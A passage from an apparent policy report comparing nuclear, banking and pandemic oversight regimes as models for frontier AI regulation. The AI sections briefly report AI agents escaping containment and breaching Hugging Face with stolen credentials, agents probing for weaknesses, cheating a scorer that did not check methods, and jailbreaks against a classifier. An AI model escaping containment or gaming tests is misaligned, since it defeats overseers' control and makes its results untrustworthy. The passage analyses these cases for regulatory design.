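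The colours, along with performance statistics that operators submit every quarter, decide a plant's place in the "action matrix". Bank regulators use capital ratios in a similar way. NRC's *Operating Reactor Assessment Program* (2026) sets out five main columns:

| Column | What puts a plant there | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing worse than Green, apart from White findings that the operator identified itself | Ordinary inspections |
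| 2 | Any other White result | Inspectors review the operator's analysis of the causes |
| 3 | One Yellow | A deeper inspection, with the NRC's own check of how far the problem extends |
| 4 | One Red, or more than one Yellow | A broad inspection, an outside assessment of the plant's safety culture and written commitments; the NRC considers orders up to a shutdown |
| 5 | The NRC lacks reasonable assurance that the operator can or will protect the public | A shutdown order |

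The numbers determine most of the early steps, but the last step is a judgment about the operator. NRC staff who want to depart from the matrix need approval from the agency's most senior official, who must inform the commissioners. The NRC can still act sooner in an emergency.

An operator facing a White, Yellow or Red finding first receives a preliminary decision. It can respond in writing or at a public conference, and can appeal the final colour. The appeal goes to the NRC itself, so the review isn't independent, but the operator can still contest the risk estimate. Anthropic had no such opportunity to contest the Commerce Department's reading of Amazon's report. But the NRC's process is slow, and the agency aims to settle a colour within 255 days of identifying the problem. *NRC Calibrates Performance Deficiency Screening Under the Reactor Oversight Process* (2026), a briefing by the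 law firm Morgan Lewis, describes a new shortcut, the "choice call", which lets an operator go straight to the final decision.

The thresholds have also become more lenient. *Staff Requirements*, a memorandum from the agency's secretary (Safford, 2026), records two decisions from January. White findings that operators identify themselves no longer move a plant up the matrix, and several White findings together no longer put a plant in column 3. The first change gives operators a reason to look for faults. The second makes less sense on the NRC's own scale. If the risks simply add up, three White faults that each raise the yearly risk by 5 in a million raise it by 15 in a million together. A single fault of that size would be Yellow and put the plant in column 3, but the three White faults now leave it in column 2.

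These changes came amid political pressure. In May 2025 the president ordered the NRC to revise its oversight to reduce unnecessary burdens, according to an NRC paper. But the commissioners told staff to support any cuts in inspection with data.

### The order that the NRC did not issue

In 2001 inspectors found a new kind of crack at another plant. It ran around the metal tubes, called nozzles, that pass through the lid of a reactor vessel. If such a crack grew large enough, the pressure inside the vessel could blow a nozzle out, and cooling water would escape through the hole. On August 3 the NRC issued a bulletin asking the most susceptible plants to inspect their nozzles by December 31 or explain why they could safely wait. Inspection required shutting the reactor down. FirstEnergy, which ran Davis-Besse, wanted to wait until the end of March 2002, when it planned to shut down for refueling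 anyway.

NRC staff drafted an order to shut down Davis-Besse, and on November 21 their managers forwarded it to the commissioners. According to NIRS, an anti-nuclear group, the staff had found that the plant failed to meet four of the agency's five safety principles. On November 29 the head of the NRC's reactor office decided that the plant could run until February 16 if FirstEnergy took extra precautions, and the agency never issued the order.

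*Clarification of the Extent of My Dissent with the Agency's Decision* (Long, 2003), written by one of the agency's risk analysts, describes the decisive meeting. A manager asked for a show of hands. The technical reviewers, including Long, favoured the order, and the managers, who outnumbered them in the room, opposed it. Everyone then agreed that a nozzle was unlikely to blow out before February 16, but Long insisted that this was different from agreeing that there was no significant safety concern.

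In March 2002, workers found that boric acid in the leaking water had eaten a pineapple-sized hole through the six-inch-thick steel lid, according to GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (2004), a report by Congress's audit agency. Only a stainless steel lining less than a third of an inch thick, which wasn't designed to hold pressure, held back the cooling water there. The lining had bulged and showed signs of cracking. If it had burst and the backup systems had failed, the core would probably have melted.

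This near-miss went no further largely because of luck. The precursor programme later classed the plant's combined faults as a significant precursor, meaning it estimated that they raised the probability of core damage by at least one in 1,000. That is at least ten times the threshold for a Red finding. Long wrote in February 2003 that when the corrosion was discovered, the staff did not yet know enough about the risk to assign a colour, and that the NRC had rightly refused to delay its response for that reason.

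GAO found that NRC inspectors had earlier known of boric acid deposits on the lid and of air monitors clogged with them, but did not recognize what these could mean or fully pass the information on. The agency had rated FirstEnergy a good performer, so it inspected the plant less and asked fewer questions. Adjusting oversight to a plant's rating saves effort at well-run plants, but at Davis-Besse it made the mistaken rating harder to discover.

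### The burden of proof and the operator's costs

The NRC's Inspector General, an internal watchdog, reported on the decision in December 2002. The Inspector General alleged that the agency had informally set an "unreasonably high burden", demanding absolute proof of danger before it would shut a plant. The legal standard allowed it to act when it lacked reasonable assurance of safety. The Inspector General also concluded that the agency had delayed largely to spare FirstEnergy the cost of an early shutdown. Reducing unnecessary burdens on operators was an official goal of the agency at the time, as it is again now.

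The commissioners replied nine days later. Meserve (2003), in *Report on NRC's Regulation of Davis-Besse*, writing as chairman on behalf of all of them, accepted part of one of the report's five findings and called the others "unjustified, unfair, and misleading". He argued that:

- the agency considers costs only once it is satisfied about safety, and its experts had agreed unanimously that a short delay was acceptable;
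- the bulletin had always allowed operators to justify a later date, and the draft order was a precaution in case FirstEnergy could not;
- an order does not require absolute proof;
- the inspection found cracks of the size and type that the staff had predicted;
- nobody knew about the corrosion in November 2001, so it was unfair to judge the decision by it.

Meserve conceded that the staff should have documented their reasons sooner and made sure they understood FirstEnergy's extra precautions.

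His point about hindsight is fair, since a decision can be reasonable and still turn out badly. But Long's objections are harder to answer because they concern what the staff knew in November 2001. The staff may have predicted the cracks' size correctly, as Meserve wrote, but the estimate covered only 65 of the plant's 69 nozzles, because FirstEnergy's own analysis had discounted the danger from those at the centre. The omitted nozzles included the one later found to have a crack around it and the two beside which the acid had eaten cavities.

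Long also thought the yardstick was too lax. By his figures, a plant about to lose a nozzle had a core damage risk of about 3 in 1,000 per year. If two of the country's 69 reactors of this general type lost a nozzle every year, the average added risk would be 2 × 0.003 / 69, or about 0.00009, which is still below the one-in-10,000 limit he inferred the agency was using. By this yardstick, two blown-out nozzles a year would have been tolerable, although the NRC's regulations call for an "extremely low" probability of even an abnormal leak.

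The staff defended the delay with guidance written for a different decision, whether a plant may change its licence. They calculated that the extra risk from January 1 to February 16 was small enough to pass. Long pointed out that the 150 days between the bulletin and the end of December would have failed the same analysis. GAO's consultants thought a proper analysis of uncertainty would have shown that the estimate was of questionable value. GAO added that even this estimate, which it considered too low, exceeded the level of risk the NRC generally accepts. The NRC (2004) complained that GAO's draft report was not balanced.

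In practice, the burden of proof seems to have shifted from operators to the staff, although Meserve was right that the formal standard did not demand absolute proof. The bulletin required operators to inspect or to justify waiting. By late November, according to Long, the question was whether the staff could show either that the plant was breaking a rule or that its risk was too high for adequate protection. Without an inspection, the staff couldn't show that the plant was leaking. Long called this reasoning circular, and Arnold and Llerena later made a similar criticism of California's reporting rule.

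The staff had better evidence than the calculation suggested. All six similar plants had already turned out to have such leaks. Even a cautious rule of thumb for small samples, (6 + 1)/(6 + 2), gives a seven-in-eight chance that a seventh would be leaking. This was a strong reason to inspect the plant, though it did not prove that a nozzle was about to fail.

The finding about cost is harder to verify. The staff considered FirstEnergy's costs, but the agency went more than a year without publishing a full rationale for its decision, so outsiders could not tell how much those costs had mattered. Without that rationale, GAO could not judge whether the decision was reasonable, and the agency could not convincingly refute a charge of regulatory capture, even if it was false.

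It is also unclear how much harm the delay could have done. GAO thought the corrosion had probably developed over several years, in which case seven more weeks would have enlarged the hole only slightly. But in 2007 the NRC learned of an analysis, commissioned by FirstEnergy, which concluded that the cavity could have formed in a few weeks. The company's earlier reports had described a much slower process. If the later analysis was right, inspecting on time might have prevented most of the damage. However, it is weak evidence, because FirstEnergy commissioned it to help win a dispute with its insurer.

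### From reactors to frontier models

Nuclear analysts work with a known design, a long record of component failures and a defined end state, core damage. A frontier model offers none of these to the same degree. Developers know how they trained a model but cannot trace most of its behaviour to particular parts, the way an engineer can trace a leak to a valve. The harms people fear range from cyberattacks to biological weapons, so there is no single end state whose probability analysts could calculate. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) lists related gaps: past incidents are a poor guide to events without precedent, many safeguards lack a long record of use, and many harms appear only after other companies have built a model into their products.

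Failure rates are also less stable when someone is trying to cause the failure. If a pump fails 2% of the time, those failures aren't deliberately timed for when its backup is out of service. But an attacker who finds that Anthropic's new classifier blocks one jailbreak will try another. AI agents may also search for weaknesses, as OpenAI's agents did in July.

In one respect, findings about one system apply to others more readily in AI than in nuclear power. The six plants that leaked were similar to Davis-Besse, but each had its own history. Copies of an AI model are identical, so a flaw found in one copy is present in all, although the safeguards around each copy may differ.

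The event tree is still useful without reliable numbers. For the Hugging Face breach, analysts would take the escape and the stolen credentials as given. The branches would cover whether the agents had a destructive aim, whether the victim detected them and whether OpenAI could stop them. Nobody has measured a rate for the first branch, but drawing the tree shows which safeguards remained, and a regulator could use that to rank warnings. OpenAI's July 5 discovery would have ranked well above the June 27 scanning, because it showed that part of the containment had failed.

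The colour bands also suggest a baseline for judging "materially increased" catastrophic risk under California's SB 53. The NRC measures each increase against the same plant's normal risk. A similar rule for AI could compare the risk from a model running with a failed safeguard to the risk from the same model when the safeguard works.

### Attempts to calculate AI risk

Researchers have begun to adapt the nuclear industry's methods to AI, as in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (April 2025). *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) is the most developed attempt to produce figures. It estimates the risk from a set of cyberattack scenarios without AI, then uses models' scores on two sets of hacking tasks, Cybench and BountyBench, to estimate how AI changes the volume of attacks, the choice of targets and the chance of success. A Bayesian network,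 which maps how each factor affects the others' probabilities, combines the estimates. Sampling from the network produces a range of possible losses instead of a single figure.

The study expresses its main result as a proportionate increase in expected harm. This is easier to estimate than total harm because errors that affect the figures with and without AI equally cancel out. But a regulator applying the rule p × e × L > C also needs the absolute loss. The study treats uncertainty about total risk as a separate result.

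Most of the inputs are judgments. The companion paper, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), collects them both from human experts and from a language model instructed to play various cybersecurity experts. It describes four checks on the simulated experts:

- whether their estimates track the difficulty of the hacking tasks;
- whether they expect more help to attackers from a model that can do harder tasks;
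- whether their estimates move in the right direction when the attacker or the defence gets stronger;
- whether their trends match those of human experts.

These checks can expose an incoherent estimator, but they don't compare its predictions with the losses from real attacks. The simulated experts may also agree because they all run on the same model, which would make their agreement weak evidence.

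Estimates built this way can easily be too uncertain to place in one band of a scale like the NRC's. In an invented example, expected harm is the product of five factors, each known only to within a factor of three in either direction. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel, and the product is uncertain by a factor of 3^√5, or about 12, in either direction. The top of the range is then about 136 times the bottom. The White and Yellow bands each span a factor of ten, so the same model could plausibly be rated White, Yellow or Red. If all five estimates are off by a factor of three in the same direction, the product is off by a factor of 243.

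Better data would narrow the range, and Davis-Besse shows the danger of using a poor estimate to delay collecting it. Long, who had promoted risk calculations at the NRC for 16 years, complained that "unreliable models were being used" to make inspection look less urgent. He wanted the agency to keep procedures that could go ahead without a risk estimate when the available one was inadequate. For AI, a similar rule would let an authority order a test or inspection on less evidence than it needs for a suspension. The July 5 discovery would have justified an inspection without any calculation of what the agents might do next.

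## Banking: triggers that oblige the regulator to act

At Davis-Besse, NRC managers were free to drop the shutdown order their staff had drafted. US banking law gives regulators less freedom. Under Prompt Corrective Action (PCA), which Congress created in 1991, regulators must restrict a bank once its capital falls below set levels. At the lowest level, they must normally close it within 90 days, even if no depositor has lost any money.

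### Why Congress limited discretion

A bank's capital is roughly what it owns minus what it owes. It belongs to the owners and absorbs losses first. If it runs out, a fund managed by the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) repays depositors, generally up to $250,000 each. Owners with little capital left therefore have a reason to gamble. For example, a bank with $1 million of capital might have the chance to make a bet that is equally likely to gain $10 million or lose $12 million. On average the bet loses $1 million. But the owners can lose only their $1 million, so on average they gain $4.5 million and the fund loses $5.5 million.

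Forbearance, which means letting a weak bank carry on in the hope that it recovers, gives the owners time to make such bets. It was common during the savings and loan crisis, named after a type of mortgage lender. *Evaluation of Prompt Regulatory Action Implementation* (2011), by the Offices of Inspector General of the FDIC, Treasury and Federal Reserve, cites an FDIC count of 1,617 banks and 1,295 savings institutions that closed or needed financial help between 1980 and 1994, at a cost of $197.6 billion.

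Supervisors had often seen the trouble coming. GAO's *Bank Supervision* (1991) examined 72 banks that were struggling to meet capital standards. In about half of the cases, supervision had neither improved the bank's capital nor fixed the underlying problem. Regulators had wide discretion and preferred to work with banks informally. GAO testified that regulators could and should have acted more strongly in 37 of the 72 cases. It also found that banks were more likely to improve after the strongest measures, although regulators may have used those measures on banks that were easier to save.

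GAO proposed "tripwires" that would require forceful action, starting with unsafe practices at banks that still looked healthy. The regulators objected that this would constrain their decisions and that nobody could quantify factors such as the quality of a bank's management. GAO replied that its plan would reduce discretion without eliminating it. Congress compromised by making the capital triggers mandatory and, in a separate section, allowing regulators to act on weaknesses in management, pay and loan quality.

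### The five capital categories

Regulators compare a bank's capital with its total assets and with its risk-weighted assets, which count riskier loans more heavily. Tier 1 capital is mostly shareholders' equity, and total capital adds some weaker forms. The ratios in the table come from GAO's *Bank Regulation* (2011) and were in force during the bank failures after 2008. Most of the consequences in the table come from the U.S. Code's *Title 12—Banks and Banking*.

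| Category | Total capital, risk-weighted | Tier 1, risk-weighted | Tier 1, share of total assets | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well capitalized | 10% or more | 6% or more | 5% or more | No special restrictions |
| Adequately capitalized | 8% or more | 4% or more | 4% or more | Limits on deposits obtained through brokers |
| Undercapitalized | Under 8% | Under 4% | Under 4% | A plan to restore capital; limits on growth, acquisitions and new business |
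| Significantly undercapitalized | Under 6% | Under 3% | Under 3% | At least one further measure, such as a forced share sale, a merger or the dismissal of managers |
| Critically undercapitalized | – | – | Tangible equity of 2% or less | A receiver within 90 days, or a documented alternative |

A bank must meet the thresholds for all three ratios to be in either of the top two categories. In 2015 regulators raised the middle column's thresholds from 6%, 4% and 3% to 8%, 6% and 4%. They also added a ratio of common equity to risk-weighted assets, with thresholds of 6.5%, 4.5% and 3%.

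Consider an invented bank with $1 billion of assets, $940 million of deposits and $60 million of capital. Bad property loans cost it $43 million over a year. Looking only at capital as a share of total assets, it falls like this:

| Date | Capital | Share of assets | Category |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 31 | $45 million | 4.6% | Adequately capitalized |
| March 31 | $35 million | 3.6% | Undercapitalized |
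| June 30 | $25 million | 2.6% | Significantly undercapitalized |
| September 30 | $17 million | 1.8% | Critically undercapitalized |

After March 31 the bank generally has 45 days to submit its plan, and the regulator has another 60 to respond. By mid-July, when that time runs out, the bank is already in the next category and the plan is out of date. The regulator must then take a further measure. The statute's default is to make the bank sell shares or merge, and to limit the interest it pays on deposits.

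From September 30 the regulator has until December 29 to appoint a receiver, normally the FDIC, to take over the bank. The regulator can choose another course only if the FDIC agrees and the regulator documents why that would serve the deposit insurance fund better, and it must renew the decision every 90 days. If the bank is still critically undercapitalized on average in the quarter that starts 270 days after it entered that category, the regulator must appoint a receiver, with a narrow exception for banks that are clearly recovering. Regulators therefore have to justify keeping the bank open, whereas NRC staff at Davis-Besse had to justify shutting the reactor down.

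### What happened after 2008

If the invented bank's books were right, closing it would cost the fund nothing, because the bank's $957 million of assets would cover its $940 million of deposits. PCA was meant to work this way, but it did not in the financial crisis. GAO found that 569 banks became undercapitalized or worse between January 2006 and September 2010. Of these, 270 failed, and every failure cost the fund money. Another 223 were still in trouble at the end of the period, 46 had dissolved at little or no cost to the fund, and only 30 were open and healthy.

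The median loss on the 270 failures was 27.7% of the bank's assets. For the invented bank this would be $265 million, so assets that it valued at $957 million would have been worth about $675 million. Closing a bank and selling its loans in a slump explains part of such a gap. But banks had also been slow to write down bad loans, as the inspectors general noted, which made their capital look better than it was.

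PCA also started late. In 108 of the 270 failures, the bank had already fallen past the first trigger when PCA began, and nearly half were undercapitalized for two quarters or less before failing. Another 25 banks failed without triggering PCA. Their median loss was 29.1% of assets, about the same as for banks that had gone through it. After adjusting for the banks' condition, GAO estimated that PCA reduced losses by one to three percentage points, a difference that was not statistically significant.

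That comparison covers only banks that failed, so it misses any that PCA kept from failing. FDIC officials told GAO that banks often hold extra capital to avoid the triggers, and nobody can count the failures this prevented.

PCA did better at its other purpose, limiting forbearance. The inspectors general checked a sample of undercapitalized banks and found that regulators had generally taken the steps the law required. They concluded that this had limited forbearance and helped stop seriously troubled banks from taking big risks to try to recover. Federal regulators told GAO that the rules also helped state officials close banks despite heavy pressure to wait. But some officials and an industry group thought large banks were more likely than small ones to get financial help or extra time.

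Where regulators had a choice, they often acted late. GAO found that 82.5% of 252 failed banks had been on a watch list within two years of failing, with a median of 631 days between listing and failure. Yet in a review of 60 banks that failed between January 2008 and June 2009, about 28% had faced no enforcement action outside PCA until their last 90 days. The inspectors general read 120 reviews of individual failures, which often concluded that examiners had identified the risks and should have stepped in sooner. Those reviews had the benefit of hindsight, but they also describe how supervisors persistently find it hard to restrain a risky business while it is making money.

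### Silicon Valley Bank

The failure of Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) in March 2023 shows that a capital ratio can be badly misleading. SVB served technology start-ups, and when their deposits surged in 2020 and 2021, it put much of the money into long-term government and mortgage bonds. Such bonds lose value when interest rates rise. But if a bank intends to hold a bond until it matures, it can record the bond at roughly the purchase price, so the loss does not reduce the bank's reported capital.

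The Federal Reserve inspector general's *Material Loss Review of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023) reports that SVB ended 2022 with $15.5 billion of equity and $15.2 billion of unrecorded losses on these bonds. Its equity was about 7% of the $217 billion of assets it had that March, and SVB counted as well capitalized. Deducting the losses would have reduced that ratio to about 0.1%, far below the 2% at which a receiver must normally take over.

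The accounting rule is defensible because a government bond pays out in full when it matures, so a bank that can wait will get its money back. SVB could not wait, because 94% of its deposits were uninsured and the depositors had good reason to withdraw their money at the first sign of trouble. On March 8, 2023, its parent company announced that SVB had sold other bonds at a loss of $1.8 billion and planned to raise new capital. Customers withdrew $42 billion the next day and asked for another $100 billion on March 10, when California's regulator closed the bank. The FDIC later estimated the fund's loss at about $16.1 billion. Even if PCA had applied, its 90-day deadline would have been far too long for this run.

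SVB's supervisors misjudged it too. Examiners rate banks from 1 (best) to 5 on capital, asset quality, management, earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market risk. They gave SVB an overall 2 until August 2022, and a 1 for liquidity in every full examination from 2018 to 2020. A Federal Reserve list of unresolved problems at SVB includes a finding on liquidity risk from November 2021. The Federal Reserve's *Key Takeaways* says that SVB "remained well-rated, even as conditions deteriorated". In the letter introducing its review, the Federal Reserve (2023) admitted that its supervisors had not acted forcefully enough.

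### Adding other indicators

Many critics of PCA want it to use more than capital. GAO tested several other measures and found that some gave one to two years' warning. At the end of 2007, loans in arrears and similar bad assets made up 3.2% of total assets at banks that later failed, compared with 1% at healthy ones. A model combining several measures estimated an average 20% chance of failure within a year for banks that went on to fail without triggering PCA, and about 3% for healthy banks. GAO took most of the measures from 1990s research rather than choosing them to fit the latest crisis.

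Even so, about four in five banks with a 20% chance of failing within the year will survive it. That risk could justify an inspection or a limit on growth, but if regulators closed every such bank, most of the closures would be false alarms. The model might also have missed SVB. It treated a large stock of securities as a sign of safety, because a bank can sell them quickly, so SVB's bonds would have lowered its estimated risk. Using more indicators does not prevent a model from being fitted to the last crisis.

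Supervisors could use their judgment to fill the gap, and the economist Kupiec (2023) told the Senate that they should have done so with SVB. In his view, SVB was probably insolvent at market prices by early March 2023, and supervisors already had ample powers under PCA and related rules. But PCA itself gives supervisors only weak discretionary power. If a regulator finds a well-capitalized bank unsafe, PCA lets it lower the bank only one category, to adequately capitalized, after notice and a chance for a hearing. For anything stronger, the regulator has to use other powers, such as a cease-and-desist order.

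When regulators rely on judgment, forbearance can return. In 1991, Congress gave regulators the power to act on weaknesses other than low capital, but the inspectors general found that most rarely used it, except for the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which used it on 21 institutions. JD Supra reported that in 2023, 32 years after proposing its tripwires, GAO again recommended triggers based on something other than capital.

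A workable compromise would require the regulator to respond to a non-capital warning with a modest step or explain in writing why it had not. PCA already requires a regulator to explain in writing why it wants to keep a critically undercapitalized bank open. It also requires an inspector general to investigate when a failure costs the fund more than $50 million. No similar review is required when regulators restrict a bank unnecessarily, so they face more scrutiny for missing a problem than for acting on a false alarm. An executive dismissed under PCA can at least petition for reinstatement and get a hearing, but has to prove that staying on would materially strengthen the bank.

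### What an automatic trigger for AI could measure

AI developers have no equivalent of a capital ratio, which banks calculate in a standard way and report every quarter. A legislature that wanted an automatic trigger would have to choose a substitute measure, and the obvious ones become outdated quickly or are easy to manipulate.

**Training compute** is the amount of calculation used to build a model. The EU AI Act already uses it to presume that a model poses systemic risk. Its great advantage is that a developer can estimate it before training starts. But *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) describes how a compute threshold went out of date almost at once. SB 1047, a California bill, would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of at least $100 million. In September 2024, the month the governor vetoed it, OpenAI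 released o1, a model that performs better with more computing power and time to work on an answer. A much smaller version, o1-mini, beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics but would almost certainly have fallen outside the bill.

The figure also depends on what counts as training. Suppose a developer spends 9 × 10^25 operations on the main training run and 2 × 10^25 on generating artificial data for it. If the data counts, the total is 1.1 × 10^26, which is over the threshold; otherwise it is under. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that developers would have a reason to choose whichever method kept them just below the threshold, much as a weak bank has a reason to delay writing down its loans.

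**Benchmark scores** are closer to what a regulator wants to know because they measure what a model can do. But if a model does better with more time, a developer near the threshold can keep its score down by testing it with less. Models can also distort scores. The scorer in the test behind the Hugging Face breach did not check how agents got their answers, so a regulator could not have told from the scores whether an agent was good at the assigned task or good at cheating. The break-in itself was still good evidence of danger.

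**Incident counts** depend on how events are grouped and how hard people look for them, as the July breach and Anthropic's later search of its logs showed. Counts also rise with use, even if each run is no more dangerous than before. If one run in a million ends in an escape, five million runs a year will produce about five escapes and 50 million will produce about 50. A regulator would therefore need the rate as well as the total.

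These indicators have different weaknesses, so a law could use all of them and let any one trigger a modest response. This would cause more false alarms. If each of three indicators wrongly flags 10% of harmless models, and their errors are independent, together they will flag about 27% (1 − 0.9³). That rate is tolerable if a flag leads to a request for test data or an inspection, but not if it leads to a suspension. PCA can make closure nearly automatic because a bank with almost no capital is, by definition, almost unable to pay its debts, whereas no compute total or benchmark score is tied that closely to harm.

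Ball and Ramakrishnan would attach the trigger to the company instead, for example to its annual spending on AI research and development. A new training technique would be less likely to make such a threshold obsolete. But spending doesn't show whether a particular model is dangerous, so the threshold can determine only which companies a regulator watches closely. The Federal Reserve used a similar rule for banks, supervising those with over $100 billion of assets more intensively. SVB passed that mark in 2020. The Federal Reserve's inspector general found that it was slow to staff the new supervisory team. A review that began in September 2021 did not lead to SVB's first downgrade until August 2022, less than seven months before the bank failed.

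## Pandemic alerts: false alarms, late alarms and suspected conflicts of interest

US banking law specifies when regulators must act and largely what they must do. The rules for the World Health Organization (WHO), the United Nations' health agency, are almost the opposite. Countries must report outbreaks to WHO early, even when evidence is limited, but one person judges whether to declare an international emergency, and the declaration doesn't oblige anyone to act. Critics accused WHO of overreacting to influenza in 2009, then of waiting too long over Ebola in 2014 and Covid-19 in 2020.

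### Four questions and one decision-maker

The procedure comes from the International Health Regulations, an agreement that binds nearly every country. WHO's *Notification to States Parties of amendments to the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2024) sets out the current text. A government that detects a worrying outbreak applies the "decision instrument" in Annex 2, which asks four questions:

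1. Is the public health impact of the event serious?
2. Is the event unusual or unexpected?
3. Is there a significant risk of international spread?
4. Is there a significant risk of international travel or trade restrictions?

If the answer to any two of the questions is yes, the government must notify WHO within 24 hours of its assessment. For a few diseases, such as smallpox and any new subtype of human influenza, it must do so regardless of the answers.

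Suppose three nurses in one hospital develop a pneumonia that no laboratory can identify, and all three are recovering. The government could answer yes to the first question, because the annex lists cases among health staff as a sign of high impact, and yes to the second, because the cause is unknown. It would then have to notify WHO even though nobody had died. Such a sensitive trigger is tolerable because a notification imposes little burden and WHO normally keeps it confidential at first.

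Declaring a "public health emergency of international concern" takes more, because the event must be extraordinary, endanger other countries through the spread of disease, and potentially require a coordinated international response. WHO's Director-General consults the affected country and seeks advice from an Emergency Committee of outside experts, but makes the final decision alone. The country can put its case to the committee, but businesses that stand to lose from a declaration have no such opportunity. The country can't delay the meeting, though it can later propose ending the emergency.

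The Director-General then issues temporary recommendations, which are not binding and lapse after three months unless renewed. In WHO's *Implementation of the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2011), a review committee led by Harvey Fineberg, then president of the US Institute of Medicine, identified the lack of enforceable sanctions as the Regulations' main structural weakness. In 2009, for example, several countries banned North American pork against WHO's advice not to restrict trade, and one ordered a cull of all its pigs, although pork did not spread the virus.

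### What WHO knew in 2009

The new influenza virus, H1N1, appeared in Mexico in early 2009. Fineberg's committee reconstructed what followed:

| Date | What WHO knew | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| April 12 | Respiratory illness was spreading in a Mexican farming community | Mexico reported a possible international emergency |
| April 25 | The same virus was in Mexico and the United States; Mexico had nearly 1,000 mostly unconfirmed cases, including 59 deaths | WHO declared an emergency |
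| April 27 | Canada, Spain and the UK had confirmed cases | WHO raised its pandemic alert from phase 3 to phase 4 and judged containment impossible |
| April 29 | Nine countries had 148 confirmed cases | WHO moved to phase 5 |
| June 11 | More than 70 countries had over 26,000 confirmed cases | WHO moved to phase 6, a pandemic, and expected it to be moderate |
| August 10, 2010 | Influenza was returning to its seasonal pattern | WHO ended the emergency and the pandemic phase |

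WHO declared the emergency under the Regulations, but the numbered phases came from its separate planning guidance and tracked how widely the virus had spread, not how sick it made people. A senior WHO official explained this to reporters two days before the move to phase 6.

Severity was much harder to measure than spread because doctors notice the sickest patients first. Fifty-nine deaths among 1,000 cases give a death rate of about 6%. If Mexico had had 100,000 infections, to use an invented figure, the same deaths would give a rate of about 0.06%.

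Later evidence did not settle the matter quickly. Of 899 patients studied in Mexican hospitals that spring, 58 became critically ill, and 41% of those 58 died. In August, advisers to the US president published a scenario of 30,000 to 90,000 American deaths. The middle and top of that range turned out to be about five times too high.

By August 2010 laboratories had confirmed about 18,500 deaths worldwide, an undercount because many people died untested. A 2012 study by Dawood and colleagues in *The Lancet Infectious Diseases* estimated that the pandemic killed roughly 150,000 to 575,000 people in its first year. That toll was in the range of an ordinary influenza season, and so lower than officials had feared, but the victims were much younger. In the United States, 87% of those who died were under 65, and working-age adults were 12 times as likely to die as in a typical season.

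### The vaccine contracts and the definition

The June 11 declaration activated contracts that governments had signed in advance to buy pandemic vaccine. Manufacturers had invested around $4 billion in developing it, according to *WHO and the pandemic flu “conspiracies”* (Cohen and Carter, 2010), an investigation for the medical journal BMJ and the Bureau of Investigative Journalism. The first doses arrived about five months after governments ordered them. By the time supplies were plentiful, public concern had faded in some countries, and tests had shown that most people needed one dose instead of two. Some governments were left with unused stock, while many poorer countries had little or no vaccine throughout.

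Because of the contracts, a great deal of money depended on the meaning of "pandemic". For years a WHO web page had described pandemics as causing "enormous numbers of deaths and illness". WHO removed the phrase in early May 2009, a month before it declared a pandemic that it expected to be moderate. Critics concluded that WHO had lowered the threshold for declaring a pandemic. Fineberg's committee accepted that the official definition had been based only on spread, but found that WHO invited suspicion by changing its documents without notice and then being reluctant to admit that it had contributed to the confusion.

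Even on WHO's account, the arrangement was badly designed, because it committed governments to purchases based on how widely a disease had spread, when the value of those purchases depended on how severe it was. A new virus no worse than a cold could have triggered them. Governments could have ordered in stages, with a right to buy more if the disease proved dangerous, but this would have saved only part of the money because they had to place their orders while severity was still uncertain.

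### Charges of industry influence

Cohen and Carter's best-documented finding concerned WHO's 2004 guidance that countries considering antiviral drugs for a pandemic would need to stockpile them. The expert who wrote that section was receiving lecture and consultancy fees from Roche, which makes the antiviral Tamiflu. He told the reporters that participants in the meeting behind the guidance had filled out declarations of interest, but WHO did not publish any.

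WHO also kept secret the names of all Emergency Committee members except the chairman. It said this protected members from outside pressure, but it also kept outsiders from checking whether members had ties to companies that would profit from a declaration. The Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe, a human rights body separate from the EU, criticized this secrecy in its resolution *Handling of the H1N1 pandemic* (2010). It also complained of wasted public money and said WHO had "vastly overestimated" the danger. Paul Flynn, the British politician who prepared the assembly's report, called H1N1 "a pandemic that never really was", according to Scientific American's *Flu experts rebut conflict claims*. Margaret Chan, WHO's Director-General, said commercial interests had never entered her decisions, according to Fierce Pharma's *WHO hits back over H1N1 conflict of interest claims*.

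WHO named the members on the day it ended the emergency. IP-Watch's *WHO declares flu pandemic over; experts behind response to be revealed* (2010) counted 15 experts and one adviser, six of whom had declared interests such as past consultancies for drug companies. WHO had judged that none of these interests required excluding anyone.

The evidence for a conflict of interest in 2004 is much stronger than the evidence that one affected the declaration in 2009. Payments from a maker of antivirals to the author of the 2004 guidance do not explain why a different group of experts later advised Chan that a pandemic had begun. The reporters identified one committee member who had received $3,000 in speaker's fees in 2009 from GlaxoSmithKline, which sold both an antiviral and a pandemic vaccine. There was good reason to disclose the payment, but it is weak evidence that a conflict of interest changed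 the committee's unanimous advice.

Fineberg's committee read WHO's internal documents and interviewed its staff, advisers and industry representatives. It found no evidence of malfeasance, or that companies had influenced WHO's decisions or tried to. In its view, WHO had delayed phase 6 until sustained spread in several regions was undeniable. But it also found that WHO:

- had no consistent measure of severity;
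- managed its advisers' potential conflicts too slowly;
- was wrong to keep the committee's membership secret for so long;
- consulted only part of the committee before moving to phase 5.

The committee did not assess whether the response was worth its cost or how individual countries had performed, so it left open whether governments had bought too much vaccine.

The review's independence was also questionable at first. Cohen and Carter pointed out that 13 of its 29 members came from the same roster of experts as the Emergency Committee, including that committee's chair. He later resigned from the review. CIDRAP's *WHO pandemic review wraps up second meeting* reported that two members had withdrawn over their links to WHO's response. No review could rule out influence that left no trace, but the critics had not produced direct evidence of improper influence.

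Fineberg's committee offered a simpler explanation: public health officials believe in erring on the side of safety. On this account, WHO was not captured, but its officials were close to alarmist. Whether that habit is a fault depends on how much harm the alarms do. It would be a clearer fault if officials were also slow to change their minds, as the Council of Europe's assembly alleged. In early June 2010 WHO's advisers thought the worst had probably passed in many places, but they waited two more months, partly to see what happened during the southern hemisphere's winter.

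### Ebola and Covid-19

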